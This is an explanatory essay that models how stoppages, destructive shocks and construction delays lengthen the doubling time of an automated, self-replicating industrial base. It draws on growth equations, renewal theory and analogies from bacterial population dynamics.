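# How random disruptions affect the doubling time of self-expanding industry

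## What a self-expanding industry is and how fast it might double

A self-expanding industry is an industrial base that can use its output to build more of itself. For example, its factories make machine tools, the machine tools make robots, and the robots staff new factories. Industry today already makes its own equipment but not its own workers, and a new factory produces nothing without workers. Robots and AI systems able to do all of the work would remove that limit, because industry could then manufacture its workers too. An industrial explosion is the scenario in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves at a fast, compounding rate. People who study it usually express the speed as a doubling time, which is how long the industrial base takes to double in size.

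Several published estimates put the doubling time of a fully automated industry at around one year, using roughly today's machines. These estimates mostly describe an industry in steady operation, but real plants break down, lose power, wait for parts and occasionally burn or flood. When a factory in a self-expanding industry stops, the industry loses the machines that factory would have made, and also the machines those would have made. It is not obvious in advance whether a few per cent of lost time would add days or many months to the doubling time.

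### The growth equation

Let K stand for the size of the base, meaning the total stock of productive capital: buildings, machines, power plants and robots. The gross rate, *a*, is the new capital that each unit of existing capital produces per year when nothing stops it. The depreciation rate, *d*, is the share of capital that wears out each year, whether or not it is running. Availability, *A*, is the long-run share of time in which capacity runs. If all output goes back into the base, then

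dK/dt = (A × a − d) × K

and the net growth rate is A × a − d. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size follows an exponential curve, K(t) = K(0) × e^(growth × t), and it has doubled once growth × t reaches the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.693. Hence

doubling time = 0.693 / (A × a − d)

Availability multiplies only the first term. A halted machine makes nothing but still rusts and ages, so idle time reduces output without reducing wear.

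The reference case uses a = 0.80 and d = 0.10 per year, with capacity running all the time (A = 1). These values are illustrative, not measured. They give net growth of 0.70 per year and a doubling time of 0.99 years. A rate of 0.70 multiplies the base by 2.01 in a year, rather than by 1.70, because machines installed in January help make machines in February. Ten years at that rate without disruptions would multiply the base by about 1,100.

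The equation assumes that all capital is of one kind, that nobody consumes any of the output, that technology stays fixed, and that a new factory starts work as soon as its parts exist. The published estimates differ mainly in how they handle these simplifications.

### Estimates from capital and from robots

The simplest way to guess at the gross rate is to divide what factories produce in a year by what the factories are worth. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) did this for US manufacturing, in a research note they describe as rough. In 2022, manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) using about $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints both figures as billions rather than trillions.) At that rate, manufacturers take about two years to add as much value as their physical capital is worth.

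Strictly, that is a payback time. In the growth equation, 2.6 divided by 5.4 gives a gross rate of 0.48 per year, and with the reference depreciation of 0.10 the doubling time is 1.8 years. Compounding shortens the figure and wear lengthens it, and the two effects nearly cancel. Davidson and Hadshar put human labour at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, which would lengthen the doubling time, but they expect round-the-clock operation to more than offset this. They also allow that superhuman AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which would bring it to roughly one year or less. That factor is a guess based on how far the best workers and firms outperform the average today. It is the least certain part of the argument, and without it the estimate stays nearer two years.

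Davidson and Hadshar's second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night puts in three times the hours, and under expert AI direction it might do twice as much per hour, so its work is worth about $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar think this calculation is too simple. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years, whereas an industry that doubles every year has to recover it in about one. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them in a year or two. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour for the cognitive work lowers it to about a year or less. They give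 this method less weight than the first. The same appendix ends by putting initial doubling times "on the order of a few years", so their "about a year" is best read as the middle of a loose range.

### The fastest balanced growth

A single ratio for all of manufacturing doesn't show how industries depend on each other. A car plant needs steel, a steel mill needs ore and electricity, and a power station needs turbines. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, traces these dependencies in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) using US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder combined the 2017 tables for 398 industries with official figures for the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

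The calculation looks for a mix of industries that can all grow in step. Write *x* for the list of every industry's output. Some of that output becomes materials for other industries, some replaces worn-out capital, and the rest becomes new capital:

x = Mx + Wx + gCx

Here M, W and C give the materials, replacement capital and capital stock that each industry needs per unit of output, and *g* is the common growth rate. A theorem about such matrices guarantees one mix in which every industry has positive output, and its growth rate is the fastest the economy can sustain. Binder calls this the Von Neumann growth rate. With one industry instead of 398, the equation reduces to output net of materials, per unit of capital, minus depreciation, which is again a − d.

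In the fastest-growing mix, construction makes up 19.5% of output, up from 4.7% in the present economy, and machinery 17.1%, up from 1.1%. Binder finds that the United States would need several years to shift to this mix, so a one-year doubling time describes an industry that has already made the shift.

Growth depends heavily on how hard the equipment works, and Binder computes it at four levels of utilisation. "Current" is the way plants operate now. "Full production" assumes no machines sit idle during the hours that plants already staff. "Emergency" puts every plant on round-the-clock staffing, as in a wartime mobilisation, but still includes realistic downtime for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last level, 168 hours a week, is a theoretical maximum with no downtime. Binder expects an autonomous robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two. Because the emergency level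 already includes some ordinary downtime, subtracting breakdowns from it risks counting them twice.

Binder then adds costs one at a time. Growth rates are per year, and each row includes the rows above it.

| | Current | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at cost | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
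| Build lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With everything except consumption included, the industrial base doubles in 1.2 years at emergency utilisation and in about nine months at 168 hours a week. The reference case, at 0.70 utilisation, falls between them.

Some rows are better supported than others. The second uses a $30,000 robot body and a middling estimate of the computing needed to replace a worker. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a later essay for general readers, that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. That is hard to reconcile with Part 1, where a tenfold rise in robot and computing costs cuts the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46. The third row doubles the capital that mining needs, to allow for poorer ores and a move away from fossil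 fuels. But when Binder models a fully electrified economy, the emergency rate falls to 0.45 with solar panels and batteries or 0.50 with nuclear power, before accounting for build lags. At those rates, an industry that gave up fossil fuels would take about a year and a half to double. The later essay accordingly puts the doubling time closer to two years than to one.

Binder's depreciation rates depend on time, not use. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year and structures 2 to 4%. The fastest-growing mix has roughly equal amounts of each, and the midpoints of these ranges average 9%, so a reference value of 0.10 is reasonable. If wear depended on output instead, Binder's growth rates would drop by about 0.025 at emergency utilisation and 0.09 at the maximum. Idle machines would then stop wearing out, so stoppages would reduce growth slightly less than the growth equation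 implies.

### Build lags

A factory under construction ties up steel and machinery without making anything, and the faster the economy grows, the more that waiting costs. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a one-industry version of the problem. If output made today becomes working capital only after a lag of L years, then, with depreciation added, growth has to satisfy

g = a × e^(−gL) − d

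The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation, so one solves for it by trial and error. In the reference case, a half-year lag lowers the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.52 and lengthens the doubling time from 0.99 to 1.3 years. A one-year lag gives a growth rate of 0.42 and a doubling time of 1.6 years. In Binder's 398-industry model, a half-year lag on all capital lowers the emergency growth rate from 0.79 to 0.58, which is nearly the same proportional drop as in the reference case.

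The build-lag row of the table assumes shorter average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Because materials arrive gradually during construction, each unit of capital waits on average only about half the construction period. As the lag approaches the doubling time, it becomes the main limit on growth, and more productive machinery does little to shorten the doubling time.

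### Slower and faster possibilities

People would want to consume some of the output, so the last row of the table uses a textbook savings rule, in which a planner weighs consumption now against growth later. The doubling time is then 2.2 years at emergency utilisation and 1.2 years at the maximum. Binder's later essay estimates 20 months if half of output is reinvested in the base.

A deeper objection is to the premise of full automation. Jones and Tonetti, who model the gradual automation of both goods and ideas, find that growth accelerates remarkably slowly, because the tasks still left to people act as "weak links" that hold back everything else. Binder replies that if humans had to keep one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and that by then machines would probably have taken over the last task too. The dispute is mostly about whether full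 automation will arrive, which the input-output tables don't show. When reposting Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo similarly argued that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

There are also reasons to expect faster growth. In Part 3, Binder lets each industry adapt its methods to cheap robot labour. Industries drop offices and other overheads that exist only for human staff, bring average plants up to the standard of the best, and build cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. The central estimate of the growth rate rises to 1 to 2 per year, a doubling time of four to eight months, still without new inventions.

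Davidson and Hadshar go much further, concluding that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days. Based on how costs have fallen with cumulative production in other industries, they expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. They use animals to set an upper bound on speed. Rat populations double in about six weeks in good conditions, and fruit fly populations double in days. They estimate that robot numbers could rise about a billionfold from today's before sunlight ran short, which leaves room for many rounds of improvement. Their conclusion is far more speculative than the one-year figure because it extends cost trends over nine orders of magnitude and, as they acknowledge, leaves out factories and other infrastructure, which might improve more slowly than robots.

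### Robot production today

No self-expanding industry exists yet. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with annual output doubling every 6 months. They made about 81,000 four-legged robots, with output doubling every 10 months, and about 570,000 robotic arms, the established product, with output doubling about every 8 years. Denain and Rivière think the humanoid trend is probably anomalous, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing.

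Humanoid robot output has kept rising, but estimates differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one count of 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, another of more than 22,000, and a Chinese alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese firms alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body gave a figure above 40,000.

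These are growth rates of yearly output, which in a young industry can far exceed the growth of the productive base. The installed stock is a better comparison. The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots operating in factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). At that rate, the stock doubles in eight years.

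Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots building robots and assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, but their findings still indicate what would slow an early build-out. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The world's supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, would currently limit humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year.

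### Three kinds of disruption

Disruptions can slow a self-expanding industry in three ways, which correspond to different parts of the equations above. One is a stoppage, in which capacity is intact but idle, for example because the power fails or a part does not arrive. Stoppages lower availability in proportion to how often they happen and how long recovery takes, measured from the start of the stoppage to the return of normal output.

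A destructive shock, such as a fire, an earthquake or a bombing, removes a share of the capital itself. K drops at once, but the surviving plants may keep working as before. If the reference case lost 5% of its capital in a day, it would need about 27 days of ordinary growth to regain its earlier size.

Construction delays leave existing plants intact and running, but they make new capacity arrive late, which lengthens the lag L. In the reference case, where the lag is half a year, five extra weeks on every project would add about three weeks to the doubling time.

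One earthquake can halt some plants, destroy others and delay the replacements. A single event, however large, shrinks the industrial base once, and growth can then resume at its old rate. Disruptions change the long-run doubling time only if they recur.

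## How stoppages lengthen the doubling time

A single industrial site that reinvests all its output might run normally for some months until a fault or shortage stops it, then return to normal output after a while. This cycle repeats, with running and recovery times that vary unpredictably. Probability theorists call this an alternating renewal process. In the simplest version, the mean running time and the mean recovery time are the only features of the disruptions that affect the site's long-run growth.

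### Availability

Write R for a running time and S for the recovery time that follows it. After n cycles the site has run for R₁ + … + Rₙ months, out of a total of (R₁ + S₁) + … + (Rₙ + Sₙ) months. Dividing both sums by n turns them into averages, and over many cycles the law of large numbers brings those averages close to the means, E[R] and E[S]. The share of time spent running is therefore

A = E[R] / (E[R] + E[S])

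Huang proves this under weak conditions in the university lecture notes *STAT253/317 Lecture 17*. The running and recovery times can follow any distribution with a finite mean. Each cycle has to be independent of the others, but the two times within a cycle may be related, so the formula still works if plants need longer repairs after running for longer.

The formula uses the mean recovery time, which can be far from the typical one. If nine halts in ten last a week and the tenth lasts 34 weeks, the mean is about a month, but a manager who had seen only a few halts would probably guess a week. Estimates based on records that leave out the rare long halts will overstate availability.

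### From availability to growth

Growth compounds, so the convenient quantity to follow is the logarithm of the site's size, ln K. Successive gains and losses multiply K, but they simply add to ln K. While the site runs, ln K rises at the rate a − d. While the site recovers, it makes nothing and still wears out, so ln K falls at the rate d. One full cycle changes ln K by

(a − d) × R − d × S

The renewal-reward theorem gives the long-run average of a quantity that accumulates in this way. If each cycle brings a random "reward", the reward per year settles down to the mean reward per cycle divided by the mean length of a cycle. The proof is short. Reward per year equals reward per cycle times cycles per year. Over a long period, reward per cycle approaches its mean, and cycles per year approaches one divided by the mean cycle length. Here the reward is the change in ln K, so

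long-run growth rate = [(a − d) × E[R] − d × E[S]] / (E[R] + E[S]) = A × a − d

This is the growth equation that the doubling time already rests on, now with a justification for treating random halts as a constant availability.

Suppose a site with the reference values (a = 0.80, d = 0.10) halts for one month after every 48 months of running, on average. Its availability is 48/49, or 0.98. Growth falls from 0.70 to 0.684 per year, and the doubling time rises by about nine days, from 0.99 to 1.01 years.

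The theorem describes long-run behaviour, which a single site can take a very long time to reach. With a cycle of 49 months, a site halts only about five times in twenty years, and by chance it could easily halt two or eight times instead. (A technical note from Australia's DST Group, a defence research body, proves that the total output of a machine alternating between working and broken is approximately normally distributed over long periods.) An industry with thousands of sites that halt independently shows the long-run behaviour from the start, because about 98% of its sites are running on any given day.

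### Frequency and recovery time

Availability depends only on the ratio of mean recovery time to mean running time. A site that halts for one day after every 48 days of running has the same availability as one that halts for a month after every 48 months, so the formula gives the same growth for both.

Repairing faster therefore helps about as much as breaking down less often. In the example, halving the recovery time to two weeks gives an availability of 48/48.5, and doubling the running time to 96 months gives the same value, 96/97. Halving the number of halts per calendar year means the site loses one month in 98, which makes availability 0.0001 higher than in the other two cases. Each of these changes removes about half of the nine-day delay.

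In the formula, growth reaches zero when A = d/a, which is 0.125 in the reference case. The industry could therefore stand idle seven-eighths of the time and still replace what wears out. An industry with a high gross rate can lose much of its operating time before it stops growing, though stoppages slow its growth well before then.

### Why growth falls by more than the time lost

In the example, the site loses 2.0% of its time but 2.3% of its growth. The difference comes from depreciation, which shrinks the base by about 0.8% during a one-month halt. After restarting, the site needs a little over four days of normal growth to return to its size before the halt, so a 30-day halt sets it back by nearly 35 days.

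Losing a small share of time reduces growth by that share multiplied by a / (a − d). The multiplier is 8/7, or 1.14, in the reference case. It is larger for slower-growing industries, because wear takes up more of their gross output. If people consumed half of the output, only 0.40 of the gross rate would go into new capital, growth would be 0.30, and the multiplier would be 1.33, so losing 1% of time would reduce growth by 1.33%.

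If equipment wore out only while running, stoppages would reduce growth by the same proportion as they reduce running time. Growth in the example would then be 0.686 instead of 0.684, shortening the doubling time by about one day.

### Restart losses

Real halts often set production back by more than the time they last, which is the only loss counted so far. A sudden stop can spoil work in progress, for example when metal solidifies in a furnace. After the restart, output may climb slowly while operators recalibrate machines and discard bad parts.

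The renewal-reward theorem handles such losses easily, because they only change the reward per cycle. If each halt reduces ln K by an extra amount c, then

long-run growth rate = A × a − d − c / (mean cycle length)

Because of the last term, the doubling time depends on how often halts occur as well as the share of time they take up. Halts that are twice as frequent and half as long leave A unchanged but double the restart losses.

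Suppose each halt also scraps one day's output. For the site that stops for a month every 49 months, this adds little, and the doubling time is still about nine days longer than without halts. For the site that stops for a day every 49 days, each halt scraps as much output as it loses to idleness, so the doubling time is about 18 days longer. Where restarts waste a lot of output, preventing halts helps more than shortening them.

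Recovery time runs until output is back to normal, so it includes the ramp-up, when the plant is already producing at a reduced rate. Suppose a one-month halt is followed by a two-month ramp in which output climbs steadily from zero to normal. Recovery takes three months, but the site loses only two months' worth of normal output. The loss is therefore smaller than if the site had been idle for the whole recovery, but larger than the halt alone would cause.

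| Each halt follows 48 months of normal running | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) | Added days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halts | 0.700 | 0.990 | 0 |
| One-month halt | 0.684 | 1.014 | 9 |
| One-month halt that also scraps half a month's output | 0.676 | 1.026 | 13 |
| One-month halt, then a two-month ramp | 0.669 | 1.037 | 17 |

The ramp nearly doubles the cost of the halt. An outage log that ends when the machines switch back on would miss that part.

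### Lessons from bacteria

The best-developed mathematics of growth that stops and restarts comes from microbiology. Bacterial populations grow exponentially when they have food, shrink when they starve, and take time to resume growing when food returns, a delay biologists call the lag.

Geisel, Vilar and Rubi (2011), in *Optimal Resting-Growth Strategies of Microbial Populations in Fluctuating Environments*, modelled a population that alternates between stress and growth. Cells die at a steady rate during stress, and growth then lags, climbing gradually to its maximum rate. They measured success by the growth rate averaged over the whole cycle, with deaths subtracted. The calculation for the industrial site is the same, with depreciation replacing deaths and the ramp replacing the lag.

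In the model, cells under stress can shut down deeply, which protects them but slows their restart, or stay active, which kills more of them but lets the survivors resume quickly. Geisel and colleagues found that staying active is the better strategy when stress is frequent but brief, and dormancy is better when stress is long. In one of their examples, the active population outgrew the dormant one although only a tenth as many of its cells survived the stress. By the same logic, a plant should stay ready to restart through a short stoppage, even if that causes some wear, and shut down fully only for a long one. But cells under stress can die about as fast as they grow, whereas idle capital in the reference case wears out at one-eighth of the gross rate, so the speed of the restart should matter more for factories than protection during the halt.

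*Non-genetic variability* (Levien, Min and colleagues, 2020), a review of such models, includes an equation with the same form as the restart formula. When an environment keeps switching between two states, the population's long-run growth rate is the average of its growth rates in each state, weighted by the time spent there, minus a penalty per switch divided by the mean time between switches. The penalty arises because, just after a switch, most cells are still the type suited to the old conditions. The effect on long-run growth is negligible if switches are rare enough.

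If switches come quickly, on the other hand, a slow responder may never finish adapting. *Constitutive versus Responsive Gene Expression Strategies for Growth in Changing Environments* (Geisel, 2011) describes cells that approach the right state for their surroundings at a fixed rate, as a plant might approach full output after a restart. When conditions change faster than the cells adapt, they hover around a state that suits neither environment. When one environment was much more common than the other, cells that ignored the changes could do better than even cells that adapted ten times faster than the environment cycled. Similarly, a plant whose ramp lasts longer than the usual gap between halts would seldom reach its normal output, and the value of *a* measured in undisturbed operation would be the wrong one to use.

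Bacteria also show what happens when units restart at different times. For *Wide lag time distributions break a trade-off between reproduction and survival* (2020), Moreno-Gámez, Kiviet and colleagues starved *E. coli* for about 32 hours, switched them to a different sugar, and filmed when each cell first divided. The lag before this first division differed by more than ten hours between genetically identical cells. Ten hours is about ten doublings, so the earliest cells could leave roughly 1,000 times as many descendants as the latest, which makes the average lag a poor guide to the population's recovery. In the formula they derived, the growth lost to restarting rises with the mean lag and the growth rate, but falls if the lags are more spread out around the same mean.

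A special case of that formula is simple enough to use for factories. Himeoka and Mitarai (2021), in *When to wake up?*, considered cells that wake at random at a constant rate. The eventual population is 1 / (1 + λ) times what it would have been without the pause, where λ is the mean lag multiplied by the growth rate. If every cell woke after exactly the mean lag, the factor would be e^(−λ), which is smaller.

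Depreciation does not affect the comparison for an industry, because running and idle plants both wear out, and λ becomes *a* times the mean time to restart. If a blackout halted every plant and they restarted at random with a mean of one month, the industry would end up 6.3% smaller than without the blackout. If every plant restarted after exactly a month, it would end up 6.4% smaller. With a year in place of a month, the losses would be 44% and 55% respectively. Random restarts lose less because the plants that restart early build new capacity while the others are still idle. This works only if the early plants can run without supplies from the idle ones. Even then, the benefit is tiny for halts of a few weeks, because an industry that doubles in a year grows only about 6% in a month, whereas a bacterial population can grow a thousandfold within the spread of its lags.

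A wide spread of lags is an advantage only over a narrow spread with the same mean. When Moreno-Gámez and colleagues selected six populations for fast regrowth over about 600 generations, the cells lost their wide spread and evolved to restart quickly and nearly together.

### Late factories

The same reasoning applies to new plants that open late. Random construction delays turn the fixed lag in Binder's build-lag equation into one that varies from project to project.

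Demographers describe growth with delays using a general formula called the Euler-Lotka equation, which *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) traces to Euler's work of 1760. For a human population, the equation multiplies the birth rate at each age by the chance of surviving to that age, discounts the product at the population's growth rate, and sums over all ages. The growth rate is the value that makes this sum equal 1, so each individual just replaces itself once later births are discounted.

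For capital, start the clock when a factory's parts are made. Nothing happens until the factory opens after a delay D. From then on it produces at the rate *a*, while its capital wears away at the rate *d*. The discounted total is a × e^(−gD) / (g + d). Setting the average of this over all projects equal to 1 and rearranging gives

g = a × E[e^(−gD)] − d

where E[…] is the average over projects.

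Two industries with the same average delay can grow at different rates. For example, every project might be a month late in one industry, while in the other one project in twelve is a year late and the rest are on time. The table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. In the right-hand column, these delays come on top of a half-year lag on all construction.

| Delay | No other lag | Half-year lag on everything |
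|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 (0.99 years) | 0.518 (1.34 years) |
| One month on every project | 0.657 (1.05 years) | 0.498 (1.39 years) |
| One year on one project in twelve | 0.668 (1.04 years) | 0.502 (1.38 years) |
| One project in twelve never finished | 0.633 (1.09 years) | 0.478 (1.45 years) |

Uneven delays slow growth less than even delays of the same total length. At a growth rate of 0.67, a factory that opens a month late loses about 5% of its contribution to growth, so twelve such factories together lose 65% of one factory's contribution. A single factory that opens a year late loses only 49%, because each further month removes 5% of what is left, which is a smaller amount each time. A factory can't lose more than its whole contribution, so delaying one project in twelve, for however long, can't slow growth more than abandoning it would, as shown in the last row of the table.

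The curve e^(−gD) bends upwards, so its average over varied delays exceeds its value at the average delay, a result known as Jensen's inequality. When the delays aren't too spread out, the average is roughly e^(−g × mean + g² × variance / 2). If the mean build time stays the same, variance in build times therefore raises growth.

Levien and colleagues explain the same result for cells. If every cell divides after exactly the same time, the population's growth rate is 0.693 divided by that time. If cells instead divide at random at a constant rate, with the same mean division time, the growth rate is 1 divided by that mean, which is 44% higher. The rate is higher because early divisions raise it more than late divisions lower it.

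They also warn that the conclusion depends on what stays fixed. If growth rates, rather than division times, vary between cells around a fixed average, the variation slows the population's growth. Similarly, *Modeling the impact of single-cell stochasticity and size control* finds that when cells divide into unequal parts, random variation may have slowed a population's growth even if the population doubles faster than its average cell divides.

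The same problem arises in construction. Suppose every project takes six months, and then half of them speed up by 50% while the other half slow down by 50%. The average speed stays the same, but projects now take either four months or twelve, so the average build time rises to eight months. Growth falls from 0.518 to 0.486 per year, and the doubling time rises from 1.34 to 1.43 years. Growth is still slightly higher than the 0.481 it would be if every project took eight months. But disruptions that make construction less predictable usually also make it slower on average, which reduces growth more than the unevenness raises it. The benefit of unevenness also disappears if the late project is a power station that the other projects are waiting for.

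### A young stock of machines

In an industry that doubles every year, slightly more than half of the equipment is under a year old, because the year's production both doubled the stock and replaced what wore out. If capital wears out at a constant rate, the share younger than *s* years is 1 − e^(−(g + d) × s). In the reference case, 55% is under a year old and 18% is under three months old. In an industry that grows 2% a year with the same rate of wear, the shares are 11% and 3%.

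New equipment tends to be less reliable. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency NIST, the failure rates of many mechanical and electronic products follow a "bathtub curve". The rate starts high, falls quickly over several weeks to a few months, stays roughly level for most of the product's life, then rises again as parts wear out. NIST says the curve also fits repairable systems, which include most factory equipment.

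No one has measured the curve for a self-expanding industry, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose machines are idle 10% of the time in their first three months and 2% of the time afterwards. In the industry growing 2% a year, machines are idle 2.2% of the time on average. In the reference case the average rises to 3.4%, the growth rate is 0.673 per year, and the doubling time is 1.03 years. That is about six days longer than if machines were idle 2% of the time at every age. An estimate based on downtime in today's mature plants would leave out most of this effect.

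The early-failure numbers are the least certain. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology*, a chipmaker's glossary, cautions that engineers typically use the bathtub curve as a visual aid and rarely have enough data to calibrate it for a real product. Much evidence supports the curve's general shape, but the early failure rate and how long it lasts will differ from one machine to another, and a design copied thousands of times may lose some of its early faults.

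Fast growth also slightly reduces the effect of stoppages. Sites that are idle today stopped when the industry was smaller, so the share of sites that are idle is lower than the share of time a site spends idle. The effect is slight for one-month halts. If sites halt independently and new ones start out running, growth in the earlier example is 0.685 instead of 0.684. The effect is larger for long halts. If sites stopped for a year after every 48 years of running, availability would still be 0.98, but growth would be 0.691. The two-state model in Levien and colleagues behaves the same way. Growth equals the time-weighted average only when cells switch states quickly compared with how fast they multiply, and is higher when they switch slowly.

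Wear-out failures, at the other end of the bathtub curve, almost disappear. In the reference case, only about one machine in 3,000 is more than ten years old, compared with three in ten in the industry growing 2% a year. A constant depreciation rate of 10% a year means that some equipment wears out in its first year and some lasts for decades, with an average life of ten years. If every machine instead worked perfectly for exactly ten years and then failed, the average life would be the same, but the Euler-Lotka equation would give a growth rate of almost 0.80 and a doubling time of 0.87 years, because hardly any of the stock would be old enough to fail. Real equipment lies somewhere between these two cases. Their doubling times differ by about 45 days, five times the effect of halting for a month every four years.

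## Why sudden losses cost more than their average

A stoppage leaves the machines intact, but a fire, flood or war destroys some of them, and the industry has to regrow from a smaller base. Such losses slow growth by more than the share lost multiplied by how often losses happen, because gains and losses in a compounding quantity multiply rather than add. For example, an industry that loses 50% of its capital has to grow by 100% to get it back.

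### Average growth and typical growth

*The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober, 2001) works through the standard example, which comes from the biologists Lewontin and Cohen (1969). Each year a population has a 90% chance of growing by a factor of 1.1 and a 10% chance of shrinking to 0.3 of its size. The average factor is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.02, so the expected size rises by 2% a year. But a typical decade has nine good years and one bad one, which leaves the population at 1.1⁹ × 0.3 ≈ 0.71 of its starting size. The tenth root of 0.71 is about 0.966, so a typical population shrinks by about 3.4% a year.

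The arithmetic mean of the yearly factors is 1.02, and their geometric mean, the constant yearly factor that would give the same final size, is 0.966. If thousands of such populations ran for 100 years, their average size would rise about sevenfold, while the median population would shrink to about 3% of its starting size. The average rises because of a few very lucky populations. Fewer than 1% of all the populations have three or fewer bad years in the century, and those account for about two-thirds of the average.

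For this reason, the University of Oslo's *Stochasticity*, a chapter of ecology course notes, takes the median as the typical population. A self-expanding industry has only one history, and luckier histories that didn't happen do nothing to speed up its growth, so its doubling time depends on the geometric mean.

### The half-variance rule

Let W be the factor by which the base multiplies in a year, with mean *m* and variance σ². Over many years ln K rises by the sum of the yearly values of ln W, so the long-run growth rate is the average of ln W. Near the mean, the logarithm is approximately

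ln W ≈ ln m + (W − m)/m − (W − m)²/(2m²)

The middle term averages to zero, and (W − m)² averages to σ². This leaves

long-run growth rate ≈ ln m − σ²/(2m²)

Here ln *m* is the growth rate of the average outcome, and the amount subtracted is the volatility drag. Over short intervals *m* is close to 1, and the formula becomes the mean growth rate minus half the variance. For example, a base that grows by 10% one year and shrinks by 10% the next ends at 0.99 of its original size, a loss of about 0.5% a year, which is half of 0.1².

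The same rule holds in finance and ecology. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) derives it for an investor's portfolio. A stock whose returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year has a long-run growth rate two percentage points below its expected return. *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (Lande, 1993) applies the rule to animal populations in a fluctuating environment.

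Steady losses cause no drag. *Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification* (2026) shows that a tax taking a fixed share of wealth every year lowers the growth of the average fortune and the typical fortune by the same amount. Depreciation at a constant rate works the same way.

The rule is an approximation for small fluctuations, but the population in Lewontin and Cohen's example can lose 70% of its members at once. The rule gives long-run growth of −0.008 per year for that example, while the exact value is −0.035. Calculating the long-run growth of an industry hit by rare, large shocks requires a formula that works for losses of any size.

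### Lande's catastrophe formula

Lande models catastrophes separately for this reason. Between catastrophes the population grows at a steady rate *r*. Catastrophes strike at random, λ times a year on average, and each removes a share δ of the population. (The symbol λ has nothing to do with the restart lags of bacteria here.) On a logarithmic scale, the population climbs in a straight line and drops by the same distance, −ln(1 − δ), at each catastrophe. Hence

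long-run growth rate = r + λ × ln(1 − δ)

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the second term lowers growth. Lande's populations also have a maximum size, but below it they grow without restraint, like the industrial base in the growth equation.

In the reference case *r* is 0.70. If the industry loses 10% of its capital every five years on average, growth falls to 0.679 per year and the doubling time rises from 0.99 to 1.02 years, or by 11 days. If it loses half of its capital every ten years, growth falls to 0.631 and the doubling time rises to 1.10 years, or by 40 days. An industry that lost half of its capital once in a decade would still end the decade about 550 times larger than it began, compared with 1,100 times larger without the loss.

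The timing of a loss doesn't affect the industry's final size, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Halving the base in the first year or the ninth leaves the same amount of capital in the tenth, provided that growth between shocks stays the same. During recovery from a real disaster, growth may be faster or slower than before.

Growth stops when the shock rate λ reaches r / −ln(1 − δ). A shock that halves the industry's capital cancels one doubling, and such shocks would have to come about once a year (λ = 1.01) to stop growth. Shocks of 10% would have to come between six and seven times a year, and shocks of 90% about once every three years and four months.

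### How much of the loss is drag

The average outcome across many possible histories grows at r − λδ, which is the result of the simple subtraction at the start of this section. The typical history grows more slowly, and the gap between the two rates is

drag = λ × [−ln(1 − δ) − δ]

The 10% loss every five years lowers the growth rate by 0.0211 per year. The mean loss accounts for 0.0200 of this and drag for 0.0011, or about 5%. For the 50% loss every ten years, the mean loss is 0.050 and drag is 0.019, or 28% of the total. Drag's share depends only on the size of each shock, not on how often shocks come.

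In the first four rows of the table, the mean loss is 2% of the base per year, but the shocks differ in size from row to row.

| Loss of capital | Mean loss per year | Drag per year | Drag as share of cost | Days added to doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% a year | 0.020 | 0 | 0% | 11 |
| 10% every 5 years | 0.020 | 0.001 | 5% | 11 |
| 50% every 25 years | 0.020 | 0.008 | 28% | 15 |
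| 90% every 45 years | 0.020 | 0.031 | 61% | 29 |
| 50% every 10 years | 0.050 | 0.019 | 28% | 40 |

A series expansion shows where the half-variance rule fits in:

−ln(1 − δ) = δ + δ²/2 + δ³/3 + δ⁴/4 + …

Multiplying the term δ by λ gives the mean loss, and multiplying δ²/2 by λ gives half the variance. The later terms hardly matter when δ is 10%, so the rule gives almost the right drag. But it gives only about two-thirds of the drag from a 50% loss and less than a third of the drag from a 90% loss.

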